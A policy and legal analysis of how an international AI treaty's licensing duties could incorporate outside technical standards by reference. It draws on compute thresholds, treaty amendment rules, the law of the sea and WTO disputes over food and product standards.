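# Referring to outside technical standards in an AI treaty's licensing duties

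## Licensing duties, technical standards and treaty text that goes out of date

A licensing duty in an AI treaty requires each member state to forbid certain AI development unless its own regulator has licensed it. The idea usually concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The treaty would also need criteria for what a developer must show to get and keep a licence. Negotiators could write these criteria into the treaty, or they could name a technical standard, which is a document of requirements or guidance that a specialist organisation writes and revises. The treaty would then give the standard legal effect without copying out its content, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. Governments already rely on this method in food trade, shipping and aviation, where technical rules change too often for diplomats to renegotiate them each time.

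Treaties bind states, so a licensing duty would reach companies only through national law. A state first ratifies the treaty, formally consenting to be bound. Its legislature then passes a law that makes it an offence to train or release a covered model without a licence and empowers a regulator to grant one. The regulator examines each developer's evidence against the criteria and grants, refuses or withdraws the licence. A state breaks the treaty if it fails to pass or enforce this law. The other parties to the treaty do not deal with developers and can hold a state only to the wording of the duty and the criteria. If the criteria are loose, two states can both comply while licensing to very different levels of safety.

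No treaty yet imposes a licensing duty for AI. The closest is a framework convention on AI, human rights and democracy, which the Council of Europe (2024), a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened for signature. Its parties must adopt or maintain measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks of AI systems, and must require testing before first use "where appropriate", but they need not license anyone. The convention also excludes most research and development on systems not yet available for use, which is the stage that a licence to train a frontier model would govern.

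Even so, the second link of the chain can vary widely under the convention, because each party has to declare how it will deal with private companies. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists three different answers. The EU will apply the convention's principles to companies through its AI Act, Norway will apply them to companies without naming a particular law, and Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures".

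### Licensing in practice, without a treaty

In 2026 the United States came close to a licensing system without a treaty or statute. On 2 June President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026). Under the order, officials were to build a classified set of tests of AI models' cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency was to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Under one clause, the order cannot be read as authorizing any mandatory licensing or preclearance. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), described the scheme as voluntary oversight short of formal licensing and warned of gaps if major developers declined to take part.

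That description is now out of date. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable, out of public use; they returned on 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request, and in July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a wider launch. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August and has kept it secret. Adam Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an article for the legal-affairs site Lawfare, calls the result a de facto licensing system. He makes the case at length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), published by the Center for American Progress. The Center is a persistent critic of the administration, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the right-leaning Foundation for American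 Innovation, had reached the same conclusion by late June.

The label seems fair as a description of what happened to the two companies, but the American arrangement lacks two of the links needed in a model for a treaty. Other governments cannot check a developer against a classified benchmark, and a treaty cannot usefully refer to one. The legal basis is also weak. A writer for Just Security, another law and policy site, argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory permit system without authority from Congress. If the United States accepted a licensing duty, it would presumably need a statute to carry it out.

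Diplomacy has made less progress. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The same month, Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

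Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. According to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), Trump warned at the same talks that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted the technology kept under human control. The most specific point to emerge was far from a duty to license developers. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that both leaders wanted humans always involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

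### Standards, regulations and the bodies behind them

Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, a standard is a document approved by a recognised body that nobody is required to follow, while compliance with a technical regulation is mandatory. A standard might describe how to test whether an AI model can find and exploit software flaws, and developers are free to ignore it. Once a law requires the regulator to refuse a licence to anyone who has not run that test, the same text becomes a licensing criterion. The OECD's *Compendium of International Organisations' Practices* makes the general point that non-binding instruments become binding when states write them into domestic law or recognise them in a treaty.

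Five organisations matter most for what follows:

- ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is a non-governmental federation of national standards bodies, one per country. It writes standards on almost everything outside electrical engineering.
- IEC, the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers electrical and electronic technology. It runs a joint committee with ISO on information technology, whose work includes AI.
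- ITU, the International Telecommunication Union, is the United Nations agency for telecommunications. States are its members, and companies can join its technical work.
- The Codex Alimentarius Commission writes international food standards. Two UN agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Health Organization, set it up in the early 1960s.
- The World Trade Organization (WTO) writes no technical standards. It administers trade agreements, some of which give legal weight to standards from elsewhere.

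### Why fixed criteria age

The proposals of 2023 and 2024 give a good idea of what would have happened if negotiators had ignored all of these bodies and written the numbers into the treaty. Most of the proposals set the threshold for regulation by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training compute tends to rise with a model's capabilities, and it depends on physical chips that inspectors can find and count. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists the proposed thresholds: 10²¹ operations from Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, 10²³ from Tolga Bilge, 10²⁴ from Robert Trager and colleagues, and 10²⁵ from the campaign group PauseAI. The highest is ten thousand times the lowest. The EU AI Act also uses 10²⁵, while President Biden's 2023 executive order and a vetoed California bill used 10²⁶.

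Any compute threshold the parties picked would have started to go out of date at once. The proposals repeatedly attribute this to algorithmic efficiency, meaning that researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less compute. If the treaty sets a threshold of C operations, and the compute needed for a given capability halves every h years, then after t years a developer who stays just under the threshold can build a model that would have taken C × 2^(t/h) operations when the treaty was signed. If h is one year (a round number for illustration, not an estimate), the factor after five years is 32. A threshold of 10²⁴ operations would then have to fall to about 3 × 10²² to cover models of the same capability.

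Other ways the treaty text can go out of date are harder to put in a formula. Experts disagree about whether to count only the main training run or also the compute that developers spend on later refinement and on running the model. If progress shifts towards those later stages, the treaty's compute threshold will measure the wrong thing, and lowering it will not fix the problem. PauseAI added a second test, for models likely to exceed the capabilities of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. A licensing threshold at that level would now cover many ordinary models, and a regulator would spend most of its time on systems that nobody considers frontier models.

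For these reasons the proposals included timetables for revision. Miotti and Wasil wanted the parties to meet at least once a year to review the threshold. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who studied compute thresholds in regulation generally, thought a revision might be due "every couple of months". The domestic texts left revision to officials, and Scholefield and colleagues list the EU's AI Office, the US secretary of commerce and a Californian state agency. Only the EU arrangement is still in force. Trump rescinded Biden's order, which had given the secretary of commerce this role, in January 2025.

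A threshold determines only who needs a licence. The rules on what an applicant must show are likely to go out of date faster, because much of the evidence would come from evaluations, the tests that developers and government institutes use to look for dangerous capabilities. Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers do not yet know how to make such tests valid, reliable and comprehensive. Small changes in how a tester words a question can change the result considerably. The UK's AI Security Institute cautioned in 2024 that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe. A treaty that wrote that year's test methods into its text would have bound its parties to methods that the testers themselves considered provisional.

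### The ordinary way to amend a treaty

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out a default procedure for amending treaties that have no amendment clause. A party that proposes a change must notify all the others, which have a right to join the negotiation. A conference adopts the new text, normally by two thirds of the states present and voting. Each state then ratifies the text under its own constitution, which in the United States usually requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The amendment binds only the states that accept it. The old text continues to apply between a state that has accepted the amendment and one that has not.

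For a licensing duty, the rule that an amendment binds only the states that ratify it may be worse than the delay in amending the treaty. Developers in one country would face the new threshold while their competitors elsewhere still worked under the old one, and a state that wanted to attract AI companies could put off ratifying.

Treaty amendments can take years to enter into force. In December 2012 the parties to the Kyoto Protocol on climate change adopted the Doha Amendment, which set emission targets for 2013 to 2020. It needed 144 acceptances and entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered. The Council of Europe's AI convention is a more recent example, though it is a new treaty and not an amendment. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from the organisation's member states (Council of Europe, 2025). In late October 2026, more than two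 years after the convention opened for signature, the Dutch government's treaty database showed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU, which is not a member state. On Heim and Koessler's schedule, a compute threshold would have needed about a dozen revisions over the same two years.

### Four places for the criteria

Drafters' first option is to put the licensing criteria in the treaty text itself. Every state then consents to every word, and nobody can change the criteria without its knowledge, but each revision has to go through the slow process just described. This suits the duty to license and the basic definitions, which should be hard to change, but not a numerical threshold like 10²⁵.

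An annex with its own, lighter amendment procedure is quicker to update than a treaty's main text. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists controlled chemicals in such an annex. In November 2019 the convention's parties agreed to add the Novichok nerve agents, and the change took effect in June 2020 without ratification. Governments still make the decision, though, and someone has to provide them with a text good enough to vote on.

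A treaty can also create a body with the power to make rules. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea created the International Seabed Authority, which writes the regulations for mining exploration on the international seabed and signs the contracts that allow companies to explore. A similar AI authority could employ its own experts and revise its criteria when it saw the need. The parties would first have to agree on its powers, voting rules and budget, and they would have to accept that it might adopt rules some of them disliked.

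The remaining option is to refer to standards written by an outside body, as the WTO's agreement on food safety refers to Codex. This needs no new institution and draws on work that engineers are already doing. The OECD counts specialised knowledge among the strengths of technical standards, and notes that they need updating more often than other instruments. The drawback is that the treaty's parties give up control over the text. The organisation that writes the standard may include companies but no governments, it answers to its own members, and it can revise the standard at times and in ways that the parties never discussed.

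A treaty can keep its criteria in more than one place. A compute threshold is a single number, and diplomats can sensibly vote on it once a year. The test methods behind a licence would run to many pages that few diplomats are equipped to judge, so an outside standard is most useful for those methods.

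## How a treaty can word a reference to a standard

Negotiators who leave the test methods to an outside standard still have to decide how the treaty will refer to it. The wording determines whether later editions apply and whether a developer can qualify for a licence in some other way. The verb determines how much freedom a state keeps when it turns the standard into national law.

The usual vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC Guide 2 (2004), a glossary of standardisation that ISO and IEC confirmed as current in August 2024. *References to standards in regulations*, a page from Croatia's national standards body (HZN), sets out the relevant definitions. They concern references in regulations but fit treaties equally well.

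### Which edition counts, and whether anything else will do

A dated reference identifies a standard by its number and its year or edition, and later revisions do not apply unless somebody changes the regulation. An undated reference usually gives only the number, and later revisions apply automatically. ISO/IEC drafting practice is the same when one standard cites another, so an undated citation means the latest edition, including any amendments.

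A general reference covers all the standards of a particular body, or all those in a particular field, without naming them individually. An early version of the glossary, from ISO (1976), used the phrase "present or future standards", so a general reference can cover standards that have not yet been written. The WTO's food safety agreement refers to Codex standards in this way. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea often leaves out the name of the body as well.

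Each of these references can also be exclusive or indicative. An exclusive reference makes the standard mandatory, because following it is the only way to meet the legal requirement. With an indicative reference, the standard is one of several ways to comply. Guide 2 classes the indicative reference as a "deemed-to-satisfy" provision, which means the regulator has to accept that anyone who follows the standard has met the requirement, but a developer may prove compliance with other evidence.

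Indicative wording is attractive while methods for testing AI models are still provisional, because a developer with a better test would not have to run a worse one. But it makes more work for regulators, who would each have to judge whether the alternative evidence was good enough. Two regulators could reach different answers about the same model. Regulators would also have to accept compliance with the standard even if the standard was weak.

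### From "conform to" to "take into account"

Suppose a standard prescribes ten tests. If a treaty requires national licensing rules to "conform to" the standard, each state must demand all ten. The phrases "base on" and "use as a basis for", which appear in the WTO agreements, give states more freedom. In food-trade disputes, WTO judges have held that a rule can be based on a standard without conforming to it, so a state might keep eight of the tests and alter two.

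"Take into account" is weaker still. The Convention on the Law of the Sea uses this phrase for pollution that reaches the sea from land or through the air, and Harrison (2007), in *Evolution of the law of the sea*, concludes that the phrase does not make compliance compulsory. In 2024 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that the rules to take into account include the Paris Agreement on climate change. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho (2025), in *The Normative Porosity of the UN Convention*, regards this part of the opinion as practically irrelevant, because states need only consider the agreement when they write their laws. If an AI treaty used the same wording, a state could consider all ten AI tests without requiring any of them.

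A state "gives effect to" a standard by putting it into national law. The convention combines this phrase with "conforming to" in its rules for coastal states. In the exclusive economic zone, which extends up to 200 nautical miles from shore, a coastal state's pollution laws for foreign ships may go no further than the generally accepted international rules. The laws of the flag state, where a ship is registered, must "at least have the same effect" as those rules. Harrison explains this minimum as a way to prevent substandard shipping, and the limit on coastal states as a way to stop them from using environmental law to obstruct navigation.

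The parties to an AI treaty would probably want the standard to be a minimum, so that cautious states could ask developers for more. A maximum would make sense only if the parties feared that governments would use licences to keep out foreign companies.

### "Generally accepted" standards at sea

The general reference entered the law of the sea because of the rules of the road, the rules for avoiding collisions between ships. Ships had followed such rules since the mid-nineteenth century, but in 1950 Manley Hudson, a member of the UN's International Law Commission, pointed out that no treaty made them compulsory. Customary law, which grows out of what states do, formed too slowly for technical rules that kept changing. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho recounts that the 1958 High Seas Convention solved the problem by obliging states to "conform to generally accepted international standards" on safety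 at sea. The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea kept the general reference and extended it to pollution.

Lawyers have argued ever since about how much acceptance is enough. In 1980 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that writes most shipping rules, asked the drafting committee for the 1982 convention to clarify whether the phrase required a rule to be in a treaty in force or only endorsed by a suitable international body. The final text leaves this unclear, and a committee of the International Law Association, a worldwide society of lawyers, later concluded that the negotiators had kept the phrase vague on purpose.

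Harrison sets out the rival tests for whether a rule is "generally accepted". W. van Reenen argued in 1981 that a rule qualifies once it has become customary law. But customary law already binds states, so the reference would add nothing, and Cavalcanti de Mello Filho finds virtually no support for this view today. Valenzuela's test was whether the treaty containing the rule had entered into force, because shipping treaties do so only when enough states with enough of the world's merchant fleet have joined. But the thresholds vary. SOLAS, the main safety treaty, needed 25 states with half the world's tonnage, while a 2001 treaty on the paints that keep hulls clean needed 25 states with a quarter of it. On Valenzuela's test, a rule could count as generally accepted even if states with three quarters of the fleet had not agreed to it.

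Bernard Oxman looked mainly at whether states actually enforce a standard, because he worried that diplomats' statements at conferences would otherwise amount to legislation. Louis Sohn thought adoption by consensus could be enough if a large majority had accepted the rule, including almost all the states with a special interest in it. Harrison leans towards Sohn's view, and also counts UN General Assembly resolutions that urge every state to follow a particular instrument.

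IMO asked this question in 1980, and in its *Written Statement of the International Maritime Organization* (2023) it acknowledges that there are still no definitive criteria. It suggests looking at how many states have joined a treaty and how much shipping they have. The choice of test hardly matters for the older treaties. In figures from the mid-2000s that Harrison cites, SOLAS covered 98.5% of world tonnage, which would pass almost any test. The sewage rules in the main pollution treaty covered only 54%, so the choice of test could change the result. Most AI standards would be in a similar position to the sewage rules for years, because they would be new and few states would have adopted them.

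A standard can qualify even if it is voluntary. Harrison notes that the International Law Commission expected the 1958 wording to cover rules that no formal treaty had confirmed, though he would require some sign that states meant the document to guide conduct or generally followed it. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho, drawing on Oxman, adds that a standard must be precise enough to produce uniform practice. A document that only told developers to consider their models' risks would fail that test, no matter how many governments endorsed it.

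### States that never joined the instrument

A general reference can oblige a state to follow rules from a treaty that it never joined. In *The Work of the International Law Association's Committee on Coastal State Jurisdiction*, Franckx (2000), the committee's rapporteur, defends this result. Franckx argues that although a treaty cannot bind a state without its consent, a state that joins the Convention on the Law of the Sea consents to a way of making law, even if it cannot yet know what rules will follow. Franckx acknowledges strong objections from scholars of international law in general and from specialists who helped write the technical rules.

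Cavalcanti de Mello Filho regards the point as settled for parties to the convention, but the main ruling he cites is less conclusive than it looks. In the South China Sea arbitration, the Philippines complained that Chinese law-enforcement ships had manoeuvred dangerously near Scarborough Shoal. The tribunal held in 2016 that the 1972 collision regulations were generally accepted and therefore applied through the convention, and it found that China had violated six of the rules. The Philippines had not joined the regulations when the incidents took place, so the ruling let a state rely on rules it had not accepted. But China had been a party to the regulations since 1980, so the tribunal did not have to impose them on a state that had not joined.

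It is also somewhat unclear what binds the state. In Cavalcanti de Mello Filho's view, the convention obliges states to legislate in line with generally accepted standards but does not make the standards themselves binding on them. That is hard to reconcile with the collision ruling, in which the tribunal applied the regulations rule by rule. The narrower reading would still be enough for a licensing duty, since companies would answer only to national law either way.

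In 1998 Franckx's committee suggested that the convention's reference to generally accepted standards had become customary law and so bound all states, including those outside the convention, but the committee's final report in 2000 limited the effect to parties. Franckx concludes that other countries should not use the convention to hold Turkey's ships to those standards, because Turkey had not joined it. Other states had joined the convention but not IMO. IMO listed ten of them in 2023, including Chad and Laos. They had accepted a duty to follow generally accepted shipping rules without having a vote in the organisation that writes most of them.

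### When the wording leaves later editions open

A reference to one named standard can be unclear too. Suppose a treaty mentions "Standard F" without a date or the words "as revised". Under Guide 2 this is an undated reference and includes later editions, but Guide 2 is a glossary, not a source of law. A court would apply the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which starts from the ordinary meaning of the words in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose.

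*Change and the Law of Treaties* (Binder, 2024) explains that courts are more willing to let a term's meaning change over time when the term is generic and the treaty is meant to last for a long or indefinite period. In 2009, for example, the International Court of Justice read "commerce" in an 1858 treaty as including tourism. "Appropriate safety tests" would be a generic term. "Standard F" is closer to a proper name, which weakens the argument for letting its meaning change, although negotiators who cite a standard presumably know how standards bodies use undated citations.

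The parties' later conduct also counts. If every party's regulator moved to the second edition without protest, a court could take this as agreement about what the treaty meant. A single party that openly kept to the first edition could defeat the argument, because the practice has to show that they all agree.

If a treaty makes a dated reference to edition 1 of a standard, judges cannot substitute edition 2, even if every expert thinks edition 1 is obsolete. The International Court of Justice held in 1950 that its duty was to interpret treaties, "not to revise them". An undated reference in an AI treaty would probably include later editions, given how fast the subject changes, but adding "as revised from time to time" would avoid a dispute about whether it does.

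### One licensing duty in three wordings

Under a hypothetical treaty with 20 parties, each state may license a frontier model only if the developer tests it in conformity with Standard F, an outside standard invented for this example. Edition 1, published in 2028, requires tests for dangerous cyber capabilities after training ends. Edition 2, published in 2030, keeps those tests and adds others at intervals during training.

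Two of the parties, Arcadia and Ruritania, have each licensed one developer. Arcadia's licensing law requires the current edition of Standard F, while Ruritania's requires edition 1. When edition 2 is published, each party's obligations depend on the final words of the treaty clause.

| Treaty wording | Arcadia | Ruritania |
|---|---|---|
| Dated: "Standard F, 2028 edition" | The state need do nothing. The developer must add the new tests, but only because Arcadian law says so. | Neither the state nor the developer need do anything. |
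| Undated: "Standard F, as revised from time to time" | The state need do nothing. The developer must add the new tests. | The state must change its law and is in breach until it does. The developer must add the tests once the new law applies. |
| General: "generally accepted international standards for testing such models" | The state need do nothing. The developer must add the new tests under Arcadian law. | If edition 2 is generally accepted, the result is the same as under the undated wording. If not, nothing changes. |

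Under the dated wording, Arcadia complies only because edition 2 kept all the old tests. If edition 2 had dropped one, Arcadia would have had to restore it in its own law, because the treaty would still require it. Arcadia could not argue that following the newer edition was close enough. The International Court of Justice rejected a similar argument in 1997 from Slovakia, which had carried out a dam project in a different form from the one it had agreed with Hungary.

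Unless the treaty allows time to adjust, the undated wording puts Ruritania in breach on the day edition 2 takes effect, even though the Ruritanian developer has broken no domestic law.

With the general wording, it is unclear when Ruritania must start applying a new edition. Suppose the standards body adopts edition 2 by consensus in 2030, and six parties are enforcing it by 2031 and eighteen by 2034. On Sohn's approach, Ruritania might be in breach from 2030, though consensus in a body whose members include companies may not count as consensus among states. On Oxman's approach, it might not be in breach until 2034. Valenzuela's test gives no date, because a technical standard does not enter into force as a treaty does. Ruritania's developer could not be sure, for up to four years, which tests the treaty required Ruritania to demand.

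All three clauses are exclusive. Adding "or by other means that give equal assurance" would make them indicative. Under the undated version, Ruritania would then have to accept tests done to edition 2. But it could also let its developer keep the licence if the developer proved that testing the finished model revealed as much as testing during training.

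## How WTO law gives force to standards written elsewhere

WTO members have fought several disputes over whether a government had based its rules on an outside standard, so trade law shows how phrases such as "base on" and "conform to" work once states disagree about them. The relevant duties are in two agreements. The Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS Agreement) covers rules that protect people, animals and plants from unsafe food, pests and diseases. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement) covers most other mandatory product requirements, from labels to electrical safety. Both exist mainly to stop governments from using such rules to keep out foreign goods.

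*A Map of the World Trade Organization Law of Domestic Regulation* (Marceau and Trachtman, 2014) describes an earlier Standards Code that had little force. The 43 parties that signed it at the end of the 1970s were urged to base national rules on international standards. But setting up a panel to hear a complaint and adopting its report both required consensus, so a government could block a case against itself. Negotiators later agreed that the code had failed to stop technical restrictions from disrupting farm trade. The SPS and TBT Agreements of 1995 bind every WTO member, and the new dispute system removed the losing side's veto.

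### Three ways to treat a food standard

Suppose Codex recommends that meat contain no more than 10 micrograms of a certain drug per kilogram. Article 3 of the SPS Agreement, reprinted in the WTO's *Major Decisions and Documents* (2018), gives an importing country three options.

A government can copy an international standard into its own law. Under Article 3.2 of the SPS Agreement, a measure that conforms to an international standard counts as necessary to protect health. It is also presumed consistent with that agreement and with the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods. Another government can still challenge the measure, but it has to overcome the presumption.

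The country can also base its rule on the standard without copying all of it, perhaps by adopting the limit but not the sampling method. A rule that adopts only part of the standard has no presumption in its favour. Article 3.1 generally requires countries to base their rules on a standard wherever one exists.

Finally, the country can set a stricter limit, such as 2 micrograms or none at all. Article 3.3 allows this if the limit has a scientific justification, or if it follows from a level of protection the country has chosen under Article 5. In practice, the country needs a risk assessment either way. It must also avoid arbitrary differences in the risks it accepts from one product to another, and must not restrict trade more than its chosen level of protection requires.

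When the scientific evidence is insufficient, Article 5.7 lets a government act provisionally on the information it has, as long as it seeks more evidence and reviews the measure within a reasonable time. A regulator of frontier AI would constantly need a rule like this, because evidence about a new model's capabilities is nearly always incomplete.

The SPS Agreement names the bodies whose standards count: Codex for food safety, the International Office of Epizootics (now the World Organisation for Animal Health) for animal diseases, and the organisations working under the International Plant Protection Convention for plant pests. A committee of all WTO members can identify others for matters they do not cover. Governments must "play a full part" in the named bodies, within the limits of their resources. If a government does not apply an important standard to imports, it should tell the committee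 why, and in particular whether it thinks the standard is too weak. The committee can then invite the standards body to look at the problem. An AI treaty could usefully copy this procedure, because regulators would often be the first to notice that a test no longer worked.

### Hormones in beef (1998)

The European Communities (EC), as the EU was then called at the WTO, banned the sale and import of meat from cattle treated with any of six growth hormones. Codex had standards for five of them, and under those standards the meat was safe if farmers followed good practice. The United States and Canada complained. In August 1997 a panel, the WTO's equivalent of a trial court, ruled against the ban. It found that the EC had not based the ban on the Codex standards or on a risk assessment, and that the EC accepted similar risks from other substances.

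The panel considered a measure to be based on a standard only if it gave the same level of protection. The WTO Appellate Body, which hears appeals on points of law, rejected this in January 1998 and held that "based on" is a looser requirement than "conform to". The negotiators had used the two phrases in different paragraphs, and the judges assumed the choice was deliberate.

The Appellate Body's other reason matters more for an AI treaty. Codex standards are recommendations, and the panel's reading would have turned them into binding rules. The Appellate Body refused to assume that sovereign states had accepted such a heavy obligation without "treaty language far more specific and compelling" than Article 3. If negotiators want an outside AI standard to be binding, they should say so explicitly in the treaty.

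The panel had also made the EC prove that its ban was lawful. It reasoned that if a state that follows a standard enjoys a presumption, a state that departs from the standard must bear the burden of proof. The Appellate Body called this a non-sequitur. The presumption is an incentive to conform, and a state that declines it is in the same position as any other defendant. The complaining state must make a prima facie case, meaning one that would succeed if unanswered, before the defending state has to respond.

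The EC still lost. It had an "autonomous right" to choose a higher level of protection than Codex, but it needed a risk assessment that reasonably supported the ban. Much of its evidence concerned whether the hormones could cause cancer in general, while the case was about the residues left in meat when farmers used them to promote growth. The EC also appealed to the precautionary principle, the idea that governments may act before the science is certain, but it had chosen not to rely on Article 5.7.

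CORDIS's *WTO ruling in favour of EU position on hormones*, a news item from the European Commission's research service, presented the result as a victory because the appeal overturned two of the panel's three main conclusions. That description was too favourable, since the ban itself had failed. The EC kept the ban, and in 1999 the WTO authorised the United States and Canada to retaliate with extra duties on European goods.

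### Product rules under the TBT Agreement

If an international standard on a subject exists or is nearly finished, Article 2.4 of the TBT Agreement requires governments to use it, or whichever parts apply, "as a basis for" any technical regulation they write on that subject. A government is exempt if the standard would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate objective, for example because of climate, geography or "fundamental technological problems". The last of these might apply to AI, but da Fonseca Azevedo (2024) notes in *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* that no WTO ruling had yet interpreted that phrase.

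Article 2.5 adds a presumption that a regulation creates no unnecessary obstacle to trade if it serves one of the objectives the agreement lists, such as national security or human safety, and is "in accordance with" a relevant international standard. This presumption protects a government less than the SPS version does, because another state can still complain that the regulation discriminates against its products.

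The presumption is also hard to obtain. Australia defended its plain packaging requirement for cigarettes by arguing that it had followed guidelines adopted under the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty. According to da Fonseca Azevedo, the WTO panel held that a government claiming the presumption must prove that it meets every condition. The panel also held that the guidelines were not a standard, partly because they did not set out product requirements "for common and repeated use". Many AI documents consist of broad guidance and could fail for the same reason.

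### Peruvian sardines (2002)

An EC regulation of 1989 reserved the name "sardines" on tins for one species, *Sardina pilchardus*, which lives mainly in the north-east Atlantic, the Mediterranean and the Black Sea. Peru exports a Pacific relative, *Sardinops sagax*. A Codex standard allowed sellers to call this fish and other sardine-like species "sardines" if they put the name of a country, a region or the species before the word. A tin of "Peruvian sardines" therefore met the Codex standard but was illegal in the EC.

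The EC argued that the Codex document did not count because only standards adopted by consensus could qualify. The WTO Appellate Body disagreed. ISO/IEC Guide 2 includes consensus in its definition of a standard, but the TBT Agreement leaves it out, and an explanatory note states that the agreement also covers documents not based on consensus. In any case, the EC had not shown that Codex lacked consensus on sardines. Under the ruling, a government can oppose a standard, lose the vote and later have that standard used against it in a trade dispute.

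The EC next claimed that it had used the standard as a basis because it had adopted the part on *Sardina pilchardus*. It argued that a "rational relationship" between the two texts was enough. The Appellate Body required a "very strong and very close relationship", and held that a standard cannot be the basis for a regulation that contradicts it. The EC also could not pick out one relevant part and ignore the rest. Its argument that the regulation concerned only one species was rejected by analogy with a law that sets the driving age at 16, which plainly affects people under 16.

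This is stricter than the hormones ruling, which allowed a food safety rule to adopt some elements of a standard and leave out others. The judges left open whether "based on" in the SPS Agreement and "as a basis for" in the TBT Agreement mean the same thing. An AI treaty that used either phrase would carry the same uncertainty.

The Appellate Body again put the burden of proof on the complaining state. Peru had to show both that the EC had not used the standard and that the standard was an effective and appropriate way to achieve the EC's aims of market transparency, consumer protection and fair competition. Peru objected that a government might not explain its aims fully. The judges replied that a complaining state can demand an explanation under the TBT Agreement and gather more information during the dispute.

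Peru won the dispute. The panel had found no proof that consumers in most EC countries had always understood "sardines" to mean only the European species, so a label such as "Peruvian sardines" would not necessarily mislead them. The EC changed its regulation the following year.

### Dolphin-safe tuna and the test for standards bodies (2012)

The TBT Agreement defines an international body as one whose membership is open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members. It does not list approved standards bodies. The judges in the tuna dispute had to decide what "open" meant.

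Some fleets in the eastern Pacific find tuna by chasing dolphins and setting nets around both. The United States refused its "dolphin-safe" label to tuna caught this way. Mexico's fleet used the method under a regional dolphin conservation agreement, the AIDCP, which had its own label based on whether any dolphins died or were seriously injured. Mexico argued that this was an international standard and that the United States should have used it.

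The WTO Appellate Body held that an international standard must come from a body with "recognized activities in standardization" and open membership. Recognition is fairly easy to show, because standard-setting need not be the body's main work, and a single standard can be enough if, for instance, many countries helped to write it. But recognition only by the countries that took part in the body's standard-setting may not be enough, because the resulting duties fall on every WTO member.

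To interpret these requirements, the judges used six principles that the WTO's TBT Committee had adopted in 2000:

- Transparency: a standards body should publish its plans, drafts and results, and give interested parties time to comment.
- Openness: relevant bodies from all WTO members should be able to join without discrimination and take part at every stage.
- Impartiality and consensus: the process should give all of them a meaningful chance to contribute, and should not favour particular suppliers, countries or regions.
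- Effectiveness and relevance: standards should meet real regulatory and market needs and keep up with science and technology.
- Coherence: standards bodies should avoid duplicating or contradicting each other's work.
- Development dimension: standards bodies should look for practical ways to help developing countries take part.

The panel in the sardines case had called these principles a "policy statement of preference". The Appellate Body gave them much more weight, treating them as a later agreement on how to interpret the treaty, because all WTO members sit on the committee and had adopted them by consensus. Parties to an AI treaty could likewise leave the conditions for an acceptable standards body to a committee decision. Such a decision would be easier to adopt than an amendment, but it could only interpret the treaty's words.

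The AIDCP failed the openness test. New members could join only if the existing parties agreed by consensus to invite them. Mexico called this a formality but could not show that any country expressing interest was automatically invited. It was also not enough that more countries had been eligible to join earlier.

The United States had therefore not breached Article 2.4. It still lost the case, because its labelling rules discriminated against Mexican tuna in breach of another article. The judges expressly left open whether an international standard must be based on consensus, because nobody had appealed that point. The sardines ruling remains the best authority that consensus is not required, but it predates the decision to treat the six principles as an interpretive agreement.

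### Which AI bodies would pass

ISO and IEC would very probably pass. Their work on standards is well known, and a national standards body can join without an invitation from a small group. Da Fonseca Azevedo reports that in 2024 their joint AI committee had 40 participating members and 25 observers, but few from Africa, Latin America, the Middle East or South Asia. This is a weakness under the development principle, but it probably does not make the committee closed. The tuna ruling dealt with accession rules that put some countries at a disadvantage, whereas countries in these regions are mostly held back by a lack of money and experts.

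The case for the ITU is even simpler, because almost every state has joined it. A very literal reader could still object to all three organisations, because the definition refers to "at least all Members" and Taiwan, a full member of the WTO, belongs to none of them. This problem did not come up in the three disputes. A panel would probably be reluctant to adopt a reading that disqualified the world's main standards bodies, but because Taiwan is important in making AI chips, a WTO member might one day press the objection seriously.

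A group of AI safety institutes would fail the WTO's openness requirement if it admitted new members as the AIDCP did. Suppose ten governments' institutes write a demanding set of tests for dangerous capabilities and admit other institutes only when all ten agree. The group would fail even if its members were experts and its tests were widely used. It could fix the problem by admitting any WTO member's institute on request, or by passing its tests to ISO and IEC for adoption. Opening the process halfway through would be risky, because participation has to be open at every stage.

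The members might have good reasons to stay closed, since a detailed test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon could itself be dangerous to share. But secret tests would be hard to fit into this system, partly because ISO/IEC Guide 2 defines an international standard as one that is available to the public. The Appellate Body did not decide whether that condition applies under the TBT Agreement.

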